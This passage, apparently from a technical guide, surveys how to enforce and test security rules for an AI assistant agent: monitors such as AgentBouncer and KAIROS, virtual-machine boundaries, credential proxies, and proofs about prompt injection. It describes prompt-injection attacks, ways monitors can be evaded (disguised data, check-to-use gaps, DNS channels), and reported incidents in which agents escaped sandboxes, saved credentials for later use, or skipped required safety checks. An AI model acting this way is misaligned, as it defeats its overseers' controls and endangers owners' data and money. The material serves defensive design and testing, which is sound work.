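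Most of the 36 successful attacks were steps that did not look harmful on their own, such as reading a sensitive file without sending it anywhere. Two succeeded because of stored decisions. In one, the model had approved a harmless read and extended its approval to a large system folder, which contained the file the attacker wanted. The model also reads the user's task and the agent's explanation, so text planted in them may influence it. Attacks that planted text in the task succeeded 14.1 per cent of the time, compared with 7.1 per cent for the others.

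An attack success rate of one in ten is too high for a rule like R1, and Joos and Pradel claim no formal guarantees. They argue that fixed rules can't replace the model. When they removed it and refused everything not on the list, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 8.2 per cent of its tasks. That comparison puts fixed rules at a disadvantage, because the list did not even let the agent write to the project's files. They did not test a sandbox that allowed writing only in the project folder, which is close to what NVIDIA recommends. Such a sandbox would probably have stopped many of the attacks while letting the agent do most of its work. It would not have stopped harm inside the project folder, where a model's judgement could help.

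AgentBouncer also depends on separation from the agent. In the tests, the container kept the tools away from AgentBouncer. On a user's own machine, the list of standard decisions would have to forbid access to AgentBouncer's files and process, but the default list forbids nothing. The way AgentBouncer receives system calls may also be unsafe. It appears to use the mechanism described in the Linux manual page *seccomp_unotify(2)*, which warns against basing security decisions on it because of the check-to-use gap. The AgentBouncer paper does not discuss this gap. The assistant's developers could use Landlock to enforce R1 and add a system like AgentBouncer to judge the actions that R1 allows.

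### What a shared kernel leaves exposed

The same kernel enforces account separation, Landlock, seccomp and no_new_privs, and the agent's code uses that kernel whenever it opens a file or a connection. If a flaw in one system call gave the agent control of the kernel, the agent could bypass the account separation, lift restrictions that no process should be able to lift, and read the bank's key from the core's memory. A single kernel flaw could therefore defeat all of these repairs, although each can still make up for a mistake in setting up another.

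Linux has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than the operating systems that Anderson considered too large to verify. A laptop runs only some of them, and seccomp reduces how many the agent can reach, but what remains is still far too much for anyone to check completely. The security code itself has had flaws. Salaün lists one, since repaired, that could give a restricted process more access than its rules allowed when a folder was moved in an unusual arrangement of file systems. Microsoft cites research suggesting that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes.

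The agent can also interfere with the core without breaking into the kernel, because both use the same disk, memory and processor. If the agent fills the disk, the core can't write to its log, and a core that fails closed will then refuse every deletion and payment. Limiting how much of each resource the agent's account may use can prevent this. To protect against flaws in the kernel, which these limits don't address, NVIDIA recommends giving the sandbox its own kernel, for example in a virtual machine.

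## Enforcement at a virtual-machine boundary or on another machine

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system. A program called a hypervisor runs it on the real computer and relies on the processor to keep the two apart. If the assistant's developers use a virtual machine to run the agent, an agent that exploits a flaw in a system call controls only that machine's kernel. The core, the bank's access key and the family photographs stay outside, under another kernel. To reach them, the agent would have to break the hypervisor or one of the simulated devices, such as a disk or network card, that connect the virtual machine to the laptop. Many agent products use a microVM, a small virtual machine that starts quickly and has few such devices. According to The Stack, a technology news site, microVMs make an escape substantially harder but not impossible.

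Isolation does not settle R2 or R3, because the agent still has to pay invoices and send emails. Something at the boundary has to check what the agent sends out.

### How KAIROS holds an agent's effects

*KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) describes a reference monitor at the boundary of a microVM. The agent inside can be any program, even a closed-source one, because the monitor does not need its cooperation. A tool call, a shell command and a script the agent wrote all reach the monitor as file operations and network requests.

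The agent sees the project folder, but its changes go to a temporary layer above the real files, much as in Tether. A firewall rule sends all network traffic to a proxy on the host (the real computer). The proxy decrypts each request and can hold it. A third channel carries the owner's task to the agent and the agent's reply back, and the monitor holds nothing on this channel.

Hempel and colleagues call a file change or an outgoing request an effect. The monitor releases each effect, refuses it or defers it. While the monitor defers an effect, the agent usually continues working:

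| Effect | What happens while the monitor defers it |
|---|---|
| Writing or deleting a file | The agent works with the changed copy, and the real file stays as it was |
| A request that changes something elsewhere, such as submitting a form | The proxy holds the request and gives the agent a stand-in reply |
| A request that fetches a page | The agent waits, because it needs the contents |

In the paper's example, an agent setting up a software project follows a web guide that tells it to install a script that runs whenever someone records a new version of the code. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so refusing them all would break ordinary work. The monitor defers the installation and the agent carries on. When the agent records a version, the script runs and tries to send out the programmer's login key. The policy forbids this, so the monitor blocks the request and discards the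 script. A monitor that could only allow or refuse would have had to decide before the script did anything suspicious. KAIROS can wait because it works like an edit automaton, suppressing an effect and inserting it later.

Deferring decisions has two drawbacks. KAIROS can discard a file change but cannot erase the agent's memory of making it, so it has to tell the agent about each refusal. Otherwise the agent might report that it had sent an email that never left the laptop. The prototype can also keep only one group of deferred effects open, so if another effect needs holding, the monitor has to decide on the earlier group first, possibly before the useful evidence appears.

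### Confinement

KAIROS gives three guarantees about confinement:

1. Every effect that leaves the virtual machine passes the monitor.
2. No effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it.
3. An effect that the monitor refuses never becomes observable outside.

These three properties hold whatever the agent does and whatever the monitor decides. Confinement provides a place to enforce the policy, but it doesn't protect anyone's money on its own, because a monitor that released everything would still satisfy all three.

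The guarantees hold only if the file, network and control channels are the only ways out of the virtual machine, and the host, the isolation layer and the monitor are trustworthy and free of relevant errors. The company that runs the language model must also not be working with the attacker, because the monitor logs the agent's traffic to that company but releases it without checking it. Running the model inside the virtual machine would remove this last assumption. Hempel and colleagues also exclude escapes from the virtual machine, hidden signals such as the timing of requests, attacks that only stop the system working, and harm from the text of the agent's reply.

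For the assistant, confinement alone almost enforces R1. If the developers share only the project folder with the virtual machine, the agent cannot reach any photographs. They also have to keep the bank's access key out of the virtual machine. KAIROS does not check what the agent does with the virtual machine's own disk, so the agent's code can read any credential stored there.

### Authorization

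Authorization means deciding which effects to release. Hempel and colleagues do not guarantee that KAIROS decides correctly, and they measure its decisions instead. The policy applies three tests to each effect:

1. If a rule forbids the effect, the monitor refuses it.
2. The values that steer the effect, such as a recipient or a command, must come from a source the policy trusts.
3. The destination must have clearance for the data.

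The monitor releases the effect if no rule forbids it and it passes the other two tests. Otherwise the monitor defers it. Suppose the owner asks the agent to email the printer and gives the address. The monitor releases the email, even if its text quotes the invoice, provided the invoice is not sensitive. If the agent instead found the address in the invoice, the monitor defers the email.

The monitor cannot track how the model turned its input into its output, so it compares text. A recipient counts as trusted if it matches a value from a trusted source, apart from capitals and spaces. An effect counts as sensitive if it contains a word or number from a sensitive file. An agent could evade this check by writing the income on the tax return in a simple code. Hempel and colleagues therefore assume, for authorization only, that the agent may follow planted instructions completely but does not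 deliberately disguise data. They claim only confinement against an agent that does disguise data.

The two-state automaton for R3 avoids this weakness because it ignores an email's contents, but it also refuses much more. Hempel and colleagues point out that if everything the agent had read affected every later decision, the monitor would defer nearly all effects after the first untrusted page.

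Another difficulty is the semantic gap. A payment reaches the proxy as a web request in the bank's own format, so a policy about destinations and values may be unable to express "above 500 dollars". The developers could block the virtual machine's access to the bank and have the agent request payments from the core, which runs outside the virtual machine. The core would then receive the amount as a separate argument and could apply R2.

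### The model that decides deferred effects

A second language model decides whether to allow each deferred effect, though a person or another policy program could do this. The model receives the task, the policy, the record of earlier effects and the origin of each value. It also has to read the untrusted text that led to an effect, so instructions planted in that text may influence its decision.

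The policy releases some effects itself and defers others to the decision model, which can release any, all or none of the deferred effects. The model cannot release anything that a rule forbids. It has no tools, and the monitor treats a failed call or an unreadable answer as a refusal. At worst, an attacker who manipulates the model gets every effect deferred in that run released.

That could still be a lot if the policy is loose. Hempel and colleagues wrote no forbidding rules for their experiments, to avoid blocking attacks they already knew about. A persuaded model could therefore have released every effect that the policy did not itself release. The assistant's developers should make R1 a forbidding rule and have the owner decide on payments above 500 dollars, so that neither rule depends on a model's judgement.

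### Results and overhead

Hempel and colleagues tested these decisions on AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks and 629 attack cases, using GPT-4.1 for both the agent and the decision model. The table includes Progent and CaMeL, two defences that work inside the agent's own software. In Progent, a model derives rules for tool calls from the task. CaMeL turns the task into a fixed program and controls where data may flow.

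| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 82.7% | 59.8% |
| Progent | 11.5% | 78.2% | 57.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.2% | 38.0% | 40.7% |
| KAIROS | 2.7% | 85.1% | 69.5% |

In a strict setting, KAIROS refused everything it would otherwise have deferred. The success rate of attacks did not change measurably, but the agent completed only 42.7 per cent of tasks when there was no attack. The policy therefore seems to provide most of the security, while deferral lets the agent complete more ordinary tasks. With deferral, the agent completed 85.1 per cent, compared with 82.7 per cent for the undefended agent, but that difference is about two tasks in a single run and could easily be chance.

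These figures measure how well the monitor authorizes calls, not how well a virtual machine confines the agent. AgentDojo simulates its tools, so the test used no virtual machine, and an adapter passed each simulated call to the monitor's decision code. Each call named the tool and its arguments, whereas a real boundary shows only file operations and web requests, so the policy would probably have to defer more often there. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and a stronger agent might disguise data better.

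Open-ended tasks were harder for KAIROS. On the AgentDyn benchmark, it reduced the attack success rate from 37.8 to 1.7 per cent, but the share of tasks completed under attack also fell, from 55.5 to 37.1 per cent. Much of this loss occurred because KAIROS held effects that later steps depended on. When an attacker repeatedly rewrote the planted text to get past KAIROS, 8.8 per cent of attacks succeeded. Those attacks exploited tasks in which the user told the agent to follow a document, and the decision model treated the document's instructions as the user's own. An owner who types "do whatever the invoice says" creates the same problem.

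In a separate measurement, the real boundary added about 1.9 milliseconds per file operation and 1.2 milliseconds per network request, which is little compared with the time a model takes to respond. A job with 10,000 operations in the project folder would take about 19 seconds longer. The decision model increased the number of tokens, the units of text that language models process, by 17.7 per cent in runs without an attack and by 33.6 per cent under attack.

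### Enforcement by the service that owns the resource

A monitor on the laptop cannot count payments that the owner's phone makes. The bank can, because every payment from the account goes through it. Suppose the bank issues the assistant a credential for payments up to 500 dollars, with a monthly total, and asks the owner to approve anything larger in the bank's own phone app. R2 would then hold even if an attacker controlled the whole laptop. However, the owner needs a bank that offers such a credential. R1 still has to be enforced on the laptop, because the bank cannot see the project folder.

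Some data services already work this way. Snowflake's *Secure AI Agents* describes a limit that the company's database service places on what agents can do in their sessions. An agent can connect as a particular user, but the service may let it write only to a test database, even if that user can write to others. The limit can remove rights but not add any. However, Snowflake applies it only to sessions it identifies as belonging to an agent. An outside agent has to declare itself or use a type of account meant for agents, so one that logged in with a person's ordinary password and didn't declare itself would presumably keep all that person's rights.

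When two companies' systems connect, the owner of the resource should make the final decision about access to it. Microsoft explains that when its repair agent connects to Google's cloud, a user can choose "write" in the agent's settings, but this grants no further permission in Google's cloud.

### Credentials the agent never holds

An agent that holds a service's credential can use it outside the core's checks, as it could with the bank's access key, and can keep it after the task ends.

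Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, which diagnoses and repairs faults in cloud services, had this problem without an attacker. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), which two Microsoft engineers published in August, describes an early test in which the agent's access token expired. The agent read its own source code, worked out how to request another token, and asked a researcher to complete the login. It then saved the new tokens for later use. At the time, its checks, its credentials and the code it wrote were all on the same machine.

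The current design keeps the agent's reasoning in a trusted runtime and runs its code in a microVM. A program there that needs to log in to a service goes through these steps:

1. It requests a credential in the usual way and receives a handle, a string that is useless by itself.
2. It sends its request, with the handle, to a proxy outside the microVM.
3. The proxy checks that the handle belongs to this tool call, destination and operation, and that nobody has used it before.
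4. The proxy replaces the handle with a short-lived credential and forwards the request.

Existing programs need no changes, and a stolen handle does not work anywhere else. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes a similar proxy that adds an ordinary secret key to requests for a named site. This is useful because many services do not accept the newer kinds of short-lived credential.

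Microsoft's documentation is less clear about who holds the credential. In one passage, an identity service issues a short-lived token to the tool's process. In another, the proxy attaches the token, so the tool's code never handles it. Hostile code in the tool's process could steal the token under the first arrangement but not the second. The documentation also calls credential theft "structurally impossible", which is too strong in either case because the proxy and the identity service could have flaws.

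Keeping credentials out of the microVM does not keep out every secret, because a permitted command may return a file that contains a password. Microsoft's engineers are trying out a filter that removes secrets it recognises from a command's output before the model reads it.

A valid credential does not make an action right, either. In another incident, the agent had to make five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third, and the agent went ahead because a similar shutdown had been safe before. The production system now lets the agent read freely, asks a person to approve changes, and blocks deletions. The engineers want a separate guard to approve low-risk changes, and say this guard is the least settled part of their design.

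### The Agent Access Model

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design that Cloudflare also published in August 2026, grants permissions per task. Each task gets a credential that expires when the task ends. The credential works only with a key that the agent's software holds and the model never receives.

The existing standard for tying a credential to such a key covers a request's method and address but not its contents, so an attacker could change an amount in the contents without invalidating the proof. To address this, Silverlock's enforcing software fixes the complete request, checks it and sends exactly that version, similar to the binding of approvals under R2.

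A task's initial permissions are the intersection of four sets, C₀ = T ∩ U ∩ A ∩ O. T is what the template for this kind of task allows, U is what the person may do, A is what the agent service may do, and O is what the resource's owner and the organisation allow. The permissions can shrink during the task but never grow, so C₀ ⊇ C₁ ⊇ C₂ and so on. Silverlock calls this rule the Trust Ratchet.

The ratchet is a more careful version of R3. When the agent asks for the tax return, the core holds back the contents and withdraws permission to email or upload anything. It also stops work already in progress under the old permissions, such as an open connection. The agent receives the tax return only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. Within a task, "exposed" never changes back to "clean". A new task that receives protected data starts in the restricted state unless an authorised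 step has lowered the data's classification.

In Silverlock's example, once a finance agent has read a protected report, it can post only a result in a fixed format, with no free text, to one channel. A ledger contains a planted instruction to send the account history to a support service. The agent could have contacted that service at the start of the task, but after it reads the report, both the tool layer and the network block the request. Silverlock acknowledges that data could still leak if someone compromised the approved channel, the fixed format allowed too much, or a route existed outside the checks.

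This reference design has no test results, and Microsoft's engineers also report no measurements of how well their controls resist attack. The approach is still spreading. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents' permissions* (2026) reports that in October Microsoft announced permissions that shrink or expire with an agent's task. It adds that an agent with suitable permissions can still read a malicious instruction in a document.

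### A flaw in the boundary

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in one of its cybersecurity evaluations had left their sandbox and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Stack, OpenAI said the design of the sandboxes was not the problem. The agents had been allowed to contact an internal proxy for software packages, and they had used a previously unknown flaw in it.

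KAIROS's proxy is in a similar position, because it reads hostile traffic and has connections that the agent lacks. The confinement guarantees assume a correct monitor, so they would fail if an agent took control of the proxy. Moving the core to another machine does not remove this risk, because the agent must still be able to send requests to the core. Developers can reduce the risk by simplifying the proxy, giving it few privileges and putting an independent restriction behind it. They should be equally suspicious of the hypervisor. *Guillotine* (2025), a proposal for containing very dangerous models, considers an AI that studies the hypervisor for weaknesses, and argues that existing virtual-machine techniques are not enough.

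In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Green (2026), a cryptographer who does not normally work on AI, reviews these events. He attributes much of the trouble to how people responded. In his account, an OpenAI team noticed suspicious activity in late May but did nothing, and the company later rebuilt an affected machine without fixing a known flaw in its Linux kernel. Detecting an attack at the boundary achieves little if nobody acts on the warning. Green thinks the known events "may be just the tip of the iceberg".

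He also mentions a later incident, in September, after which OpenAI paused training runs of its latest internal model. An agent had reached an outside chatbot through DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Name lookups are easy to overlook as a channel. KAIROS assumes that its three channels are the only ways out, and that assumption would be false if the monitor did not check name lookups.

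James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, said in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that the companies' explanations were plausible but hard to verify fully without more detail.

### A boundary that somebody set up wrongly

Anthropic disclosed similar breaches in its own evaluations and attributed them to human error involving an evaluation partner. The UK's AI Security Institute later reported further incidents from its tests of both companies' models. A sound design gives no protection if the people who install it leave open a connection it was supposed to close.

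Defaults can make such errors harder to notice. GitLab, which runs agents on software projects, puts each run in a sandbox. If the machine lacks the permissions to create the sandbox, the run continues without one by default, with only a warning in the log. Administrators can now choose to make the run fail instead. That setting is not fully reliable, because it depends on detecting the sandbox program, and a project that supplies its own software image can include its own version of that program. For R1, the assistant should start the agent only after a test deletion outside the project folder has failed.

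In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software company, argues that the OpenAI incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He recommends giving a control no points if nothing enforces it, one if the agent can ignore it, and three if the kernel enforces it and nobody can lift it. This scale is useful for comparing products, and tighter privileges might well have limited what the agents reached after leaving the sandbox. But good configuration does not remove an unknown flaw in a proxy that the agents have to use.

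### Trusted programs that act on the agent's output

Confinement ends when the monitor releases an effect. For example, after KAIROS merges a changed file into the real project folder, the owner's other programs can open that file with the owner's full privileges.

OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives an example from the company's coding agent. The agent may change files in its workspace, which can include a locally installed code formatter. If the user's editor runs that formatter on every save, any changes the agent made to it will run outside the sandbox. OpenAI makes some configuration folders read-only for this reason but acknowledges that harmful changes remain possible elsewhere in the workspace.

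Ziv Karliner, whose company Pillar Security sells protection for agents, writes in SC Media that his researchers found seven cases in which restricted agents escaped through trusted software outside. He concludes that the boundary must include every system that can receive, trust or act on an agent's output. For the assistant, that could mean the owner's spreadsheet program. If the agent saves a spreadsheet containing a macro, and the owner opens the file and lets the macro run, the macro could delete the photographs without a request reaching the core. The owner can open the agent's files in a viewer that does not run code, or in a second virtual machine.

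### The confused deputy

Suppose a false invoice leads the agent to pay a fraudster 499 dollars. The agent stays inside the virtual machine and never sees the bank's key, and the bank receives a valid request below R2's limit. The agent is a confused deputy. Moving the core further away does not help, because the core is supposed to accept the request. A narrower permission helps by limiting who can be paid. If the task's credential allows payments only to the printer's known account, the invoice cannot redirect the money, though the agent could still overpay the printer.

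The problem grows when several people share an agent. If an office gives the assistant every employee's permissions, a junior employee could ask it for a payment that only the manager may make. Microsoft's engineers avoid this by using the caller's role to set the agent's tools, credentials and stored memories before it starts to reason. They also limit changes to shared memory, because the junior employee could otherwise teach the agent a habit that affects the manager's next session.

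Their documentation describes an exception. If the agent's own account lacks permission for an operation, the system can ask the user for approval and then act with that user's credentials. The agent can therefore use the authority of anyone who approves without reading closely, so the approval request needs the same protection as an approval under R2.

What an agent reads is harder to control than what it does. Silverlock gives the example of an agent that serves Alice, who may see revenue figures, and Bob, who may not. If the agent summarises a discussion using Alice's figures and later reuses the summary for Bob, it discloses the figures without taking any forbidden action. Silverlock does not claim that anyone can build a complete solution today. An organisation can run a separate agent for each person, or limit a shared agent to what everyone may see, but either choice makes the agent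 less useful for collaborative work.

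## How the enforcement is tested

After developers put R1 in the core and give the agent its own account or virtual machine, they still have to find out whether R1 holds. Sending the core one request shows only how it handles that request. A proof can cover every possible request, but somebody has to check its assumptions separately. A suite of attacks measures how often the whole system fails, but only against those attacks.

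### Requests sent directly to the core

The simplest tests leave out the window and the model. A test program connects to the core as the agent would, sends a request and examines the result. For R1, the developers could create a temporary project folder, put decoy photographs outside it, and run these cases:

| Case | Request | The test passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed | Delete a draft in the project folder | The draft is gone and the log has an entry |
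| Forbidden | Delete a photograph by its full path, by a path with upward steps, or through a link | The core refuses and the photograph is still there |
| Near miss | Delete a file in the neighbouring folder "project-old" | The core refuses and the file is still there |
| Malformed | A message with two path fields, no path, or an enormous path | The core rejects it, deletes nothing and keeps running |
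| Replayed | A deletion the core once allowed, sent again after the owner has narrowed the project folder | The core refuses |
| Core unavailable | Any deletion while the core is stopped or cannot read its policy | No file disappears |

The test program has to check both the core's reply and the disk. Chrome's programmers have found that code can report a bad message and then carry on with the operation, so a core could return "refused" and still delete the photograph. The allowed case is needed because a core that refused every request would pass all the other cases. The unavailable case should run under the agent's own account, because a stopped core is harmless only if the agent has no other way to delete files.

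To test the gap between check and use, the developers can build a version of the core that pauses after its check. The test swaps a folder for a link during the pause, lets the core continue, and then counts the photographs. Without the pause, a program that makes the swap at random moments may miss the gap thousands of times, and the developers could mistake that luck for safety.

Replays deserve more attention in the tests for R2. The tests should include attempts to use an approval twice, after it expires, and for a payment that differs from the approved amount by one digit.

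### Removing the rule

Tests can pass for the wrong reason. For example, if the decoy photographs are read-only for the core's account, the operating system refuses every deletion, and the forbidden cases pass even if R1's check never runs.

To detect this, the developers can delete the check from a copy of the source code and rerun the tests. At least one test should fail. If they all still pass, they provide no evidence about the check. The developers should use a copy because a switch that turns R1 off in the finished product could be used to bypass it.

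Smaller changes to the core show which details the tests cover. If the core compares paths as plain text instead of folder by folder, the "project-old" case should fail. If it stops following links, the link case should fail. If it allows requests when it cannot read its policy, the unavailable case should fail. Programmers call this mutation testing, which DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward set out in *Hints on Test Data Selection* (1978).

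Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* reports more than 9,500 tests across the toolkit's packages. That suggests careful engineering, but it doesn't show how many of the tests would fail if someone removed a particular check, which would be more informative than the number of tests.

### Simulating a compromised front end

Tests can also check whether the core withstands a front end that an attacker controls. Chromium (2013) does this with a set of "security exploit" browser tests, which simulate a compromised renderer that can send any message to the browser process.

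In several of these tests, the renderer loads an ordinary or blank page. The test code intercepts the renderer's message reporting what it has loaded and changes the address to that of the Chrome Web Store or a browser extension, both of which have powers that ordinary pages lack. The browser process should detect that this renderer may not show such a page, and kill it. The test passes only if the renderer process ends and a counter records exactly one termination for a bad message, with the expected reason code. Without the check on the reason code, a renderer that crashed by accident could make the test pass.

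Other tests check whether an attack does damage. In one, the test code sends a message to create a file in an extension's private storage, then a second message to write a page into that file. It then opens the file's address in a new tab and checks that a file-not-found error page appears. A renderer working normally would first send a request to open the storage. The test omits that request because the attack did not need it and a compromised front end need not follow the usual order.

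The tests don't need a real exploit, because the browser process receives only messages and the test code can send the same ones an attacker would. A real exploit would also depend on an unfixed flaw in the renderer, so a test that used one would stop working once somebody fixed the flaw.

People who search for new flaws can use the same shortcut. Chromium's *Security for Agents*, a guide for AI agents that audit the browser, tells them to turn on a feature that lets scripts in a page call the browser's internal message functions. If that doesn't work, they may change Chromium's source code, but only code that runs in the renderer. An auditor who changed the browser process could create the flaw they reported. The guide also requires a visible effect outside the program, such as a crash with a memory error or a stolen cookie, and does not accept log messages as evidence.

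Simulations can go wrong in less obvious ways. One group of Chromium's tests imitates a compromised renderer by starting the browser with web security turned off. According to a warning comment in the code, this also turns off some of the browser process's own checks. The developers have disabled the only test in that group because Site Isolation now blocks the step the test relied on to produce the illegal request. A design change can therefore leave a rule without a working test, and developers have to notice when this happens.

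To test enforcement in the assistant, the developers can replace the agent with a short script that has the agent's account, connection and sandbox. The script should send forged messages, impersonate the settings program, report approvals that nobody gave, and try to delete a photograph without contacting the core. This is better than asking a real model to misbehave, because if the model declines to delete the photograph, the core never receives the request and the test does not check R1.

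### Finding routes around the check

Both kinds of test cover only the requests somebody thought of sending. Complete mediation requires a check on every route to a protected operation, so the developers also have to examine the code.

The developers can start by listing everything in the core that can destroy a file. This includes more than calls to the delete function, because a program can also empty a file, overwrite it, or move another file over it, and a library or shell command may do any of these for the core. For each entry, they trace backwards to see whether R1's check always runs first. This is feasible for a small core but not for an operating system.

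Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, automated part of this work for Linux. They wanted to know whether the kernel always calls a security hook before it touches a protected object. Their tool, CQUAL, analyses source code without running it, using labels attached to the types of variables:

1. Each protected object, such as an open file, starts with the label "unchecked".
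2. Passing the object to a security hook changes its label to "checked".
3. Functions that carry out protected operations accept only objects labelled "checked".
4. The tool follows objects through the code and reports any path on which an unchecked one reaches such a function.

The analysis covers paths that no test has run. It found several possible flaws, and Zhang and colleagues showed that one was exploitable. When a program asked to lock a file, the kernel checked the file, but later code looked it up again by number. Another part of the program could change which file the number referred to in the meantime, so the kernel might lock a file it had not checked. Ordinary tests would probably have missed this check-to-use gap.

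The labels show only that some check came first, and it could have been the wrong one. In a companion paper, Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang (2002) recorded the operations and hooks of a running kernel and looked for inconsistencies between them. This method can expose a wrong check, but like any test it covers only the code that runs.

The assistant's developers can get a similar guarantee from a language with strict types. The delete function would accept only a "checked file", a kind of value that only R1's check can create. Code that tried to delete an unchecked file would fail to compile. The rule would not cover deletions by libraries and shell commands. To look for these, the developers could run the assistant for a few weeks, record every deletion at the system-call level, and compare the record with the core's log. A deletion with no matching log entry would suggest a way around the check.

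### Fuzzing

A fuzzer is a program that generates huge numbers of inputs, often by altering valid ones, and monitors how the software being tested handles them. Many fuzzers also track which parts of the code each input reaches and keep altering the inputs that reach new parts. Microsoft fuzzes the Agent Governance Toolkit continuously.

Fuzzing suits the core's parser, but a fuzzer usually detects only crashes and memory errors, and the core could delete a photograph without causing either. The developers therefore have to define what else counts as a failure. For R1, the fuzzer could compare the folder of decoys with a saved list after every message and report any difference.

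Checking which decoys survive reveals forbidden deletions but not wrongful refusals. To detect both, the fuzzer needs the correct answer to each request it generates.

### Cedar and its formal model

Differential testing uses a second program to supply the correct answer. Cedar, an open-source language Amazon developed for writing access rules, is a good example. A Cedar engine takes a policy, a request and facts about the people and resources involved, and decides whether to allow the request. The Agent Governance Toolkit accepts rules written in Cedar.

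In *How We Built Cedar* (2024), Disselkoen and colleagues describe how Amazon's engineers wrote the engine twice. The production version is in Rust and has to be fast. The other version is a formal model in Lean, the proof-checking language that Agenra also uses. The model can be slow, so its code can stay close to the definition of the language. The engineers then worked in two directions:

- They proved properties of the model, for example that it refuses a request unless some rule permits it, and that a rule forbidding a request always overrides one permitting it.
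- They generated random policies, facts and requests, gave them to both versions, and investigated every case in which the answers differed.

The proofs apply to the model, and the random tests give evidence that the Rust version behaves like the model. Writing the proofs exposed four bugs in Cedar's policy validator, which checks policies for mistakes before anyone uses them. Differential testing and other randomised tests exposed 21 more bugs in various parts of Cedar, even though the engineers also used code reviews and ordinary tests.

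The two versions could still share a mistake if the engineers misunderstood the same point when writing both. This kind of testing also cannot show that a program calls Cedar before it acts, or that it gives Cedar the right facts. If the core wrongly reported that a photograph was in the project folder, a correct engine would allow the deletion.

For R1, that last problem is most of the difficulty, so the developers should test the part that locates files. They could write a simple model that represents the disk as a table of folders, files and links, and works out where each path leads. The test program would generate random tables, build the matching folders on a real disk, and check that the core and the model allow the same deletions.

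### seL4

A proof about the production code itself would remove the need to sample. seL4 is a microkernel, a very small operating-system kernel that leaves drivers and file systems to separate programs. Klein and colleagues (2009) proved in *seL4* that the kernel's C code behaves only in ways its formal specification allows. The proof rules out whole classes of error, such as writing beyond the end of a memory area.

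The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code, a tiny fraction of Linux's size. The proof took about 20 person-years, including time spent developing reusable tools. Testing had exposed 16 defects in the C code before the proof was finished, and the proof exposed another 144. These counts show that many defects can remain in a kernel that appears to work, though they are not a fair comparison of the two methods because far more effort went into the proof.

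The 2009 proof assumed that the hardware, the compiler, the assembly code and the code that starts the kernel were correct. Researchers later extended it to the compiled program on some processors, which removed the need to assume the compiler was correct. They also proved that the kernel stops programs from interfering with each other's data without permission. The proofs apply to particular versions and settings, and do not rule out leaks through timing, such as how long an operation takes.

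If the assistant ran on seL4, a compromised agent could not change the core's memory unless one of these assumptions failed or the developers had given it access. This would be much stronger evidence of separation than anyone has for an ordinary laptop. However, seL4 contains no rule about photographs, so the file system, the core and R1 would all run on top of it, and each would need its own tests or proofs, as the Python code around Agenra's proved core does.

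### Proofs about agent defences

In two papers from November 2026, Dongol, a researcher at the University of Surrey, proves statements about whole agent designs. The proofs are mechanised, meaning a program called Isabelle/HOL checks every step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) starts from the difficulty that a useful agent reveals some private information on purpose. An assistant that answers meeting requests has to disclose parts of its owner's calendar, so it would break a rule against all disclosure.

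Dongol instead compares the agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and the same monitor, but whose model never obeys text planted by an attacker. A leak exists when the attacker can tell apart two runs that have the same attacker input but different secrets. The agent is "relatively secure" if every leak it has also exists in the reference agent.

The central result, the fence theorem, covers a monitor that, when the agent first reads untrusted text, permanently removes every tool that planted instructions could use. With this monitor, the agent is relatively secure for every plan against an attacker who sees the content and order of outgoing messages but not their exact timing. The theorem assumes that each planted instruction causes a single call, and that the model obeys on a schedule that does not depend on secrets or on the monitor's replies.

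Dongol also gives verdicts on 25 small example agents. Ten are secure, nine leak, and for six the verdict depends on what the attacker can see or on some further assumption. Many of the secure verdicts cover only the one attack in the example. Two results bear directly on the assistant's rules:

- If the owner approves the use of a tool, planted instructions can spend that approval on a different message. If the owner approves the exact message, this fails, though an attacker who can observe timing may still learn something. This supports binding each approval under R2 to one complete request.
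- If the monitor withdraws the sending tool only after the agent has read an untrusted email, an instruction in the email can send out private data that was already in the agent's memory. R3 has this weakness if a new conversation starts "clean" with notes from an old one.

The theorems apply to a real program only if it satisfies seven assumptions. One is complete mediation, so the proofs cannot replace the search for routes around the check. Two others are that attackers cannot see refusals and cannot write to the sources the agent trusts. Dongol points out that a calendar accepting invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source.

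The largest restriction is that the proofs cover only agents whose steps a trusted planner fixes before they read anything untrusted. In the assistant, the model chooses each tool call as it goes along, which Dongol explicitly leaves out. The proofs also don't establish whether the agent is useful, since a monitor that denies every call counts as relatively secure.

The companion paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), covers unwanted actions instead of leaks. Its example is an agent that has to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay a second person as well, obeying it violates "relative integrity", because the reference agent never makes two payments for this task. If the instruction is to change the payee to Mallory, obeying it does not violate the property, because an attacker could have achieved the same result with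 an invoice that named Mallory from the start. Even a design with this property therefore needs R2, or a list of known payees, to protect its owner from a false invoice.

Dongol generated the first paper's proofs with the help of Claude Code. Isabelle checks the reasoning regardless of its source, so the use of AI matters less than it might seem. Errors are more likely in the definitions, because Isabelle would also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. A person therefore had to compare the definitions with the paper.

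The proofs are useful for testing even where they do not apply directly. Dongol notes that each proof of a leak contains a concrete test, consisting of two secrets, one attacker input, and an observation that differs between the two secrets. For R3, the developers could prepare two tax returns with different incomes, run the assistant on each with the same planted email, and compare everything that leaves the laptop. Replacing the model with a script would make the comparison easier, because the model's wording can vary by chance.

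### An attack suite with no failures

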